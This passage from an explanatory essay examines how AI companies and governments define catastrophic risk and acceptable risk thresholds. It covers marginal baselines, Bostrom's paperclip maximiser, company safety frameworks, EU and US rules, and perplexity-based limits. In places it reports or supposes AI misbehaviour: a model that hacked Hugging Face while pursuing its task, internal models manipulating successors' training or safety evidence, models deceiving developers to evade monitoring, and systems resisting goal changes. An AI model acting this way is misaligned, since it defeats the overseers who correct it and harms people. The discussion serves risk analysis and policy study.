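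A relative limit is even worse because the increases compound. If each model may raise the existing risk by 10%, the risk could be more than ten times as high after 25 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if developers keep using existing models as the baseline.

European transport regulators apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one. But a new AI model is often used alongside existing models, so the total risk can rise even if each model is no riskier than the last.

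Fixing the baseline at some past date prevents this drift. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as having to steer between fixed historical standards and marginal ones. A fixed baseline gets harder to reconstruct as attackers and defenders change their methods. It can also count a danger that competitors' models have already created against a new model, even though blocking that model might not make anyone safer.

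Including competitors' future models in the baseline is riskier. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Some published estimates of marginal risk cover AI in general rather than a single model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then estimates how much the risk rises when every attacker in a scenario makes full use of it. To compare the result with a limit for its own model, a company would still have to work out that model's share of the increase.

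*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no comparable baseline without AI, because people can't lose control of systems that don't exist. Compared with a world without AI, all of the risk is marginal, meaning that AI adds it. This marginal risk can look small only if the baseline already includes other dangerous AI.

### Releases, years, users and tasks

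A limit on each release doesn't cover models that a company uses but doesn't release. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", although it appeared to be more powerful than the company's best public model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions.

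This matters most for loss of control. Anthropic's policy treats systems used heavily inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of danger from misaligned AI. Such a system might manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Several later releases could then share a flaw that began in a model no customer ever used, and a limit that applied only on release day would come too late to prevent this.

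The unit also determines how strict a limit is. The table shows what a worldwide limit of 1 in a million a year would allow per unit if there were 20 releases a year and a billion users each gave AI one task a day.

| Unit | Number in a year | Highest risk per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Release | 20 | 1 in 20 million |
| User | 1 billion | 1 in a quadrillion (1 followed by 15 zeros) |
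| Task | 365 billion | 1 in 365 quadrillion |

Even a limit as strict as one in a trillion per task would allow a 31% chance of catastrophe every year if the tasks were independent. They probably aren't, because copies of one model carry out many of them and a flaw in that model could affect every copy.

Limits per user or per task suit accidents that become more common as people use AI more, but not the theft of a model, since one thief may be enough to cause the harm however many honest users there are. A limit per release gives the company some say in what counts as a new release, and Anthropic suggests that one risk analysis might cover a broad category of models. For extinction, a yearly limit on everything a company does seems best, because the company can't meet it by splitting or merging releases, or by using a model only internally.

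### What the two numbers must have in common

A p(doom) can be compared with a limit for one model only if both refer to the same event and the same period. The forecaster also has to specify how the risk is spread over time, what companies and governments will do about it, and how much of it comes from that model, including its use inside the company that developed it. Whoever sets the limit has to choose a baseline and a unit, and decide what share of the total acceptable risk one model may account for.

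Whether a model passes can depend on how much of the worldwide risk is attributed to it. Suppose again that the world's limit is 1 in a million a year, divided equally among 20 releases, and that someone puts this year's worldwide risk at 1 in 10,000. If they attribute a tenth of that risk to one new model, its risk is 1 in 100,000, which is 200 times its share of the limit. If they attribute a ten-thousandth to it, its risk is 1 in 100 million, which is a fifth of its share, so it passes. In both cases their p(doom) is the same and the worldwide risk is 100 times the limit.

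## How did the feared event change once limits had to be written down?

Anyone who limits the risk from a model has to specify the event they want to prevent. People who state a p(doom) usually mean an event described in arguments that predate OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The people who first made those arguments weren't writing rules, so they didn't need to identify the machine that would cause the disaster or explain how anyone would notice it coming.

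### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom reasoned that high intelligence doesn't bring human values with it, so a superintelligence could have any goal, even one as pointless as making as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to keep that goal, since letting its programmers change it would mean fewer paperclips. Anyone who tried to stop it would probably fail, because it could plan better than they could. People would die as a side effect, when its factories used up what humans need to live.

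According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips make a good example because they seem harmless and nobody is likely to build a machine that maximizes them. Other versions use goals that somebody might actually choose. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that turns all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In a 2008 example from Yudkowsky, a machine meant to make people smile fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

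Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would protect its goal assumes, as he said himself, that the machine has a clearly identified top goal. He allowed that people may not have one, but he recommended giving a superintelligence one so that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly. Developers train today's language models on text and feedback instead of writing in a top goal, and they can't be sure what goals, if any, result. Anyone who applies Bostrom's argument to these models therefore has to show separately that the models would protect their goals.

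Bostrom named no particular system and gave no date or probability for the disaster. He called his paper a "cartoonish sketch". He was warning against the assumption that a very intelligent machine would have humanlike motives, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to show that the assumption could be wrong. He did write that there was no good reason to treat the chance of superintelligence within some living person's lifetime as negligible. He expected people to build superintelligence sooner or later, and thought it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. The overall risk therefore seemed lowest if they built it, with great care, as soon as possible.

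### From a possible mind to a particular model

A ban on any model that would turn the Earth into paperclips would be unworkable, because every developer would appear to comply until one of them broke the rule, and by then nobody could enforce it. A workable rule has to refer to something an inspector can observe beforehand in an existing model. It also needs what security engineers call a threat model, which describes who or what might cause the harm, by what steps, and what abilities each step requires.

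OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the model's ability to the harm, and to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The paperclip maximiser meets the last three conditions, but nobody has a test for it, and the causal path to disaster depends on inventions that nobody can yet describe.

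OpenAI decided that three dangers met all five conditions. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds applies when a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Researchers can test for this by comparing people who use the model with people who have only older tools. For cyberattacks, the higher threshold, called "Critical", applies when a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

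The third danger is AI that speeds up AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold turns this idea into a measurable rate of progress. It applies if AI causes an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

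A model has already crossed one of these thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI thought that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. OpenAI had published the threshold in April 2025, well before it judged any model to have crossed it. Two people who disagree about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone could still agree that Astra met the description. That is a large advantage over Bostrom's argument, although the tests measured what Astra could do, not how likely it was to cause a disaster.

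### How much harm counts

A threat model describes how harm could happen, but someone still has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

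OpenAI's own definition comes from the 2025 framework. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but its assessment of Astra two weeks later still referred to the 2025 version.

| | California and New York | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
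| Or money lost | More than $1 billion of damage to property | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Timing | A single incident | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |
| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades control | Helps with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or speeds up AI research |
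| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material" risk | A "meaningful increase" in risk |

These texts all quantify severity but describe likelihood only with adjectives, so they contain only half of a risk threshold. A developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fifty-death accident can't tell from the Californian definition whether that risk is "material".

The limits also imply a dollar value for each person harmed. A limit of 50 casualties or $1 billion equates each casualty with $20 million, about twice the value that American agencies put on preventing a death. OpenAI's vaguer figures imply something like $100 million. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that set the limit at 100 people, or $10 million each. A later Assembly analysis gives the limit as 50. Legislators probably settled the number by negotiation, since nothing about AI makes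 either figure the obvious choice.

The legal definition leaves out some events that most people would call catastrophes. Its clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't apply if a hacker uses a model to bring down a power grid but directs the model at every step. OpenAI's framework does cover attacks that people direct. The legal definition also leaves out cases where a model helps a gang build an ordinary bomb, however many people the bomb kills.

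OpenAI now uses both definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, uses the threshold of fifty deaths or $1 billion, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The minimum death toll for a catastrophe under one definition is at least forty times that under the other.

A footnote in OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* expressly included existential risk among the catastrophic risks the framework covered. The 2025 definition doesn't mention it. Extinction still qualifies, since it would kill thousands of people, but the definition no longer distinguishes it from an accident that kills 5,000.

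### What the smaller event leaves out

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the legal minimum of fifty. One advantage of such a low minimum is that it also covers a sudden disaster that kills everyone, so the probability of that disaster can't be higher than that of a fifty-death event with the same cause. But this bound is very weak. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts' median probability by 2050 was about thirty times as high for a disaster of roughly that size as for one that kills a tenth of humanity. A limit that developers could realistically meet for the smaller event would allow far too much risk of the larger one.

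Extinction requires further steps after the smaller event, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors, scattered across very different places, have to be unable to adapt or recover. A test showing that a model helps novices make a known pathogen provides evidence about the start of this sequence but almost none about its end.

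The gradual loss of control that many people include in their p(doom) also fits the legal definition badly. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't realistically take them back, without anyone dying, and property might even gain value. Because there is no single incident, a developer applying the Californian definition wouldn't have to count this as a catastrophic risk.

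Influence on public opinion is also hard to fit into these definitions. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped using it to track persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses of its models and watch for violations. A shift in what voters believe is hard to measure and seldom immediate, so it fits OpenAI's five conditions poorly. The company's 2026 document for regulators does list harmful manipulation, but describes the company's approach as exploratory.

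A threshold for misuse is easier to write than one for a model that pursues its own goals. In a biological attack, a terrorist supplies the motive, so testers need to measure only how much the model helps. For loss of control, they also need to know what the model is inclined to do. Bostrom took the machine's ability for granted and argued about its goals, which capability thresholds mostly ignore.

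OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that the people monitoring it can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control. If testers find no evasion, the model may be well below this tier, or it may have reached it and be hiding the evasion successfully. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI's 2025 framework put self-replication and the undermining of safeguards on a list for further research. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that framework clearer than the old one but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a similar problem across twelve companies, whose measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to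 look for dangers outside their chosen categories. That is a serious omission if Bostrom was right that a superintelligence could act in ways its makers hadn't foreseen.

### Does the old argument survive?

One view is that Bostrom's argument survives in a more modest form as "loss of control". California law counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible route to catastrophe. It also defines a "critical safety incident", which can include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control into three degrees by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, and "strict" loss of control includes human extinction.

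Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is also still in use. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's warning that AI could improve itself faster than people can understand or supervise, until people lose practical control of its development.

The mistake made by Bostrom's programmers looks less far-fetched than it did in 2003. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its model guidelines to put what people intend above the literal wording of their instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the change to scrutiny of the model that hacked Hugging Face while pursuing a goal it had been given. The hack was a real case of a system using harmful means to pursue its task, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would resist correction or kill anyone.

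Others could reply that threat models have replaced the old argument. Someone who thinks the paperclip maximiser is nonsense can still accept OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because both dangers exist even if no machine ever has goals of its own. Even "loss of control" no longer has one meaning. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions require a superintelligence and others don't. Some treat the loss as practically irreversible, while a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that merely breaks its operators' rules. The term can therefore apply to an ordinary malfunction, which can be explained without Bostrom's argument.

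The second view is right about misuse, but concern about loss of control still depends on Bostrom's argument. If a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt, that argument is the reason to treat the deception as a warning of catastrophe. It no longer has to involve paperclips or even a single overriding goal, but it does have to explain why a more capable system might keep resisting control and why people might then be unable to stop it. Without that explanation, the deception would still be worth fixing, but it would be hard to see why it belongs in the same law as nuclear weapons.

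## What have companies and governments put in their rules?

AI companies and governments have written many numbers into their rules, including death tolls, sums of money, amounts of computing power and rates of technical progress, but none of the main rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies had an early chance to set one in May 2024, when they made a joint promise at an AI summit in Seoul.

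### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. A company could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place, but it had to explain how it chose the threshold.

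By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no risk tolerance in any of them that combined a severity with a probability. For example, no company promised that a model would add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident with a thousand deaths. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

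SaferAI, the organisation behind the evaluation, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of good practice, since the criteria come from the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed. SaferAI also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. But anyone can confirm that the probabilities are missing by reading the frameworks. SaferAI also found that no company had documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to explain how the thresholds were chosen.

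The table shows how five companies describe the harm they want to avoid and how likely they would allow it to become. Anthropic's wording comes from its July 2026 policy, and the other companies' wording comes from their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Harm to avoid | Words for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause it |
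| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A "meaningful increase" in risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | A "heightened risk" |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | The model would "uniquely enable" the outcome |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

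Google DeepMind went furthest in declining to say what risk it would accept. It called its capability levels for misaligned models exploratory and explicitly attached no risk acceptance criteria to them, though misaligned models are much of what people have in mind when they state a p(doom). Two other companies did include likelihood. NVIDIA multiplies it by severity and observability to get a score, and Cohere grades it from "low" to "very high". Neither connects its grades to a particular chain of events leading to a disaster.

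Companies left out some numbers that would have been much easier to supply than a probability of catastrophe. For example, none promised that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards would succeed. Testers can measure that rate for a given set of attacks, but attackers invent new ones, so a model that passes in March may fail in June. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not guaranteeing that its protections will always be good enough.

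xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds, a change outsiders could notice only because the draft had been specific. SaferAI doesn't report why xAI removed them.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, whatever its competitors did. It didn't attach a probability to "acceptable".

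The early policy did set numbers for testing, which made it possible to identify where Anthropic fell short, and problems arose within a year. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy had also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale took a model past a threshold. Anthropic conceded that it couldn't predict such a margin with confidence using its methods.

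By 2025, Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic added would be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this reasoning central. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on all developers, and that it could no longer promise to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did.

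The policy now has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks all developers should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its plans for itself are more modest. It plans to log all important AI development work, run ambitious security projects, examine its models' behaviour and publish the findings. It will try to follow the industry column when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

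In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who fairly describes version 3 as abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the delay to safety work and not to any incident. Anthropic still pauses, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

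Competition explains why a company might not bind itself to a limit that its rivals ignore, but not why the industry column, which describes what everybody should do together, also has no numerical limit. Anthropic's reason is that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks for a "strong argument", and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

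The policy is more exact about capability. One of its thresholds applies if AI systems doing AI research double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Someone with the right data could check whether that had happened, but they still would not know how probable a catastrophe had become. Version 3 of the policy did introduce regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes as quantifying the risk from all its deployed models.

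### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or society. The AI Office's *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. A company that signs commits to deciding whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable, and to using that decision when choosing whether to develop, sell or use the model.

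Two of the code's measures determine how much of this involves numbers. Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate in words, as Ziosi and colleagues noted. Measure 4.1 requires them to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and including estimates of risk in the definitions is optional. Developers must then justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

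Suppose a developer's tier for biological weapons begins when a model can complete 80% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. Its new model completes 70%, but the testers think better instructions might have raised that by as much as 15 points. Because 85% would be above the threshold, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. The developer cannot learn from this procedure whether a model at 80% creates a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, or which of those would be acceptable.

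The code therefore requires a company to estimate the probability of harm and to have criteria for acceptable risk, but the criteria do not have to use the estimate and can be based on capability alone. The code is still stricter than the Seoul commitments, because a regulator receives the company's reasoning before the model goes on sale.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant's estimated risk with a published limit, but the AI Office would have to show that a developer's reasons for calling a risk acceptable were inadequate. That would be difficult, because the developer will usually know far more about the model than the officials do.

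### American laws, the White House accord and the Paris Call

California and New York put numbers on the severity of a catastrophe but describe its likelihood only in words. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little, because a commitment to keep a risk below 0.1% is much easier to break than one to keep it "appropriately low".

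The Californian law also uses a numerical threshold, covering only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less, including some that advanced the state of the art. Better algorithms accounted for much of the improvement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. Computing operations are easier to count than the probability of catastrophe is to estimate, but the law's fixed figure became outdated within about a year of its passage.

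The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers:

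- The company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks whether these controls work.
- An outside auditor checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of these layers sets a maximum level of risk. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits while accepting very different risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". That gives too little credit to the outside auditors, who might catch a company whose safeguards don't work, but they would have no agreed standard for deciding whether working safeguards were enough.

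The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration signed six weeks later, on 9 November, was no more specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

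In Congress, people have argued more about who should have power over AI companies than about how much risk those companies may impose. A draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin objected that it would also make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, including mandatory tests and a regulator able to ban a model's release. The law might also forbid companies to train or deploy models above a certain capability without suitable safeguards. UA.News' Chinese edition reports that he left the thresholds to the regulator. The figures he gave were for how long a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. The wait would give people time to find problems but wouldn't define how safe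 the model had to be.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different sort of limit, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A company could cross each successive limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

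To measure how smart a model is, they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower figures mean better prediction on both measures, so a limit would be a minimum, and a developer would need better safeguards before training a model whose loss fell below it.

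OpenAI published its own measurements to get this started. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomed them as useful information that the company had shared at some disadvantage to itself. Tenobrus, a METR employee commenting personally, thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. McCandlish's figures a few days later supported that criticism of computing power.

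The first difficulty is that scores are hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who made the case for the measure, acknowledges this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Companies could solve much of both problems by letting an auditor test every model on the same secret text.

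Anthropic's chief science officer raised the main objection, which a common test wouldn't answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and shared the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But loss measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can make it much more capable without changing the loss measured in the first stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column combines results from many tests of ability into one score.

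| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss is also an unreliable guide to capability among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130 and 140.

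Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure once a limit depends on it. A company near the limit could stop improving the first stage of training and put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could increase the risk, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers never intended. He would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also wants a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

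Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI had already said perplexity should be used with other evaluations. A low loss could still be a useful early warning because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be before training ends. A larger gap in the proposal is that Altman and Brockman gave no value for the first limit. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they also named no deadline, arbiter or role for government.

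Even with a specified value, this would be a capability threshold, not a limit on risk, because a loss of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. Estimating that chance would require a separate argument about what such a model could do, what it might tend to do, and how well its safeguards would hold. When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

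### Reasons for leaving the probability out

Critics of numerical limits usually begin with the poor quality of the estimates, as Koessler and colleagues did in 2024. Cohere went further and left autonomous AI out of its framework because it considered studies of how likely such capabilities are, and how likely they are to cause harm, methodologically immature. Immature studies are a good reason to distrust a precise probability but not to ignore the danger, because leaving it out has much the same practical effect as assuming its probability is zero.

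Capability thresholds have also become harder to apply. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that uses capability thresholds because risk estimates are subjective may therefore rely on subjective judgement anyway. The problem is probably smaller for capability thresholds than for risk estimates, because testers can watch a model succeed or fail at a task.

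Another obstacle is that a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do with a general-purpose model. This objection is weaker against the limits Koessler and colleagues suggest, which apply to specified harms, because companies already choose a few such harms for their capability thresholds.

Nobody has clear authority to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei wants a regulator to set capability thresholds. The most detailed government-backed rules, in the European code, have a regulator behind them but leave developers to choose the criteria for acceptable risk.

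Companies that agree on a risk limit together may face legal trouble. In September 2026, six days after the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slowing down, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Infobae reports that the subscribers alleged the companies had made an agreement that would restrict improvements to the products they paid for. A limit set by law would avoid most of this legal risk, which is one reason companies ask for legislation. The risk doesn't prevent a single company from publishing its own limit.

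SaferAI replies to all these objections that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, and that outsiders find it harder to examine a tolerance the company hasn't stated. An explicit figure also makes it obvious when a company later relaxes its standard, as Anthropic's three-month deadline for testing did.

The same reply applies to Anthropic's stated aim of ensuring that its models' benefits exceed their costs. Like the official weighing a $100 billion safety rule, an executive who approves a release on that basis assumes the risk is below some figure, whether or not anyone has written it down.

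In his November essay, Amodei writes that we can never reduce the risks of AI to "precisely zero" but can make them "very small" with the right choices. Thezvi, who quotes the essay at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful systems. Even if they are, a company still has to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone counts as very small.

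## How is the probability of harm from a particular model calculated?

There is no accepted way to calculate whether an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The most detailed calculations for AI so far concern crime. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating how much more damage attackers would do with help from an AI model of a given ability, and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

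### Splitting an attack into stages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* begins with the choice of a scenario, which specifies the attacker, the target and the type of attack. SaferAI's categories allowed 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, mostly attacks that are already common and that AI could plausibly make easier. The nine range in sophistication from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a government's best hackers stealing weapons designs.

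For each scenario, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

An attack's success depends on many separate things, so the researchers divide the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and then taking control of its important machines. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. They then multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the one before, as Carlsmith did with his premises.

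They first estimate all of this for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures come from police, government agencies and security companies, and mostly date from before criminals used AI widely. This evidence is patchy because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A specialist therefore reviewed each set of estimates. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three.

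### Estimating what AI changes

The best evidence about AI's effect would come from experiments that compare people with and without a model. These experiments are expensive, go out of date when a better model appears, and are hardly possible to run with government spies. SaferAI instead relied on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.

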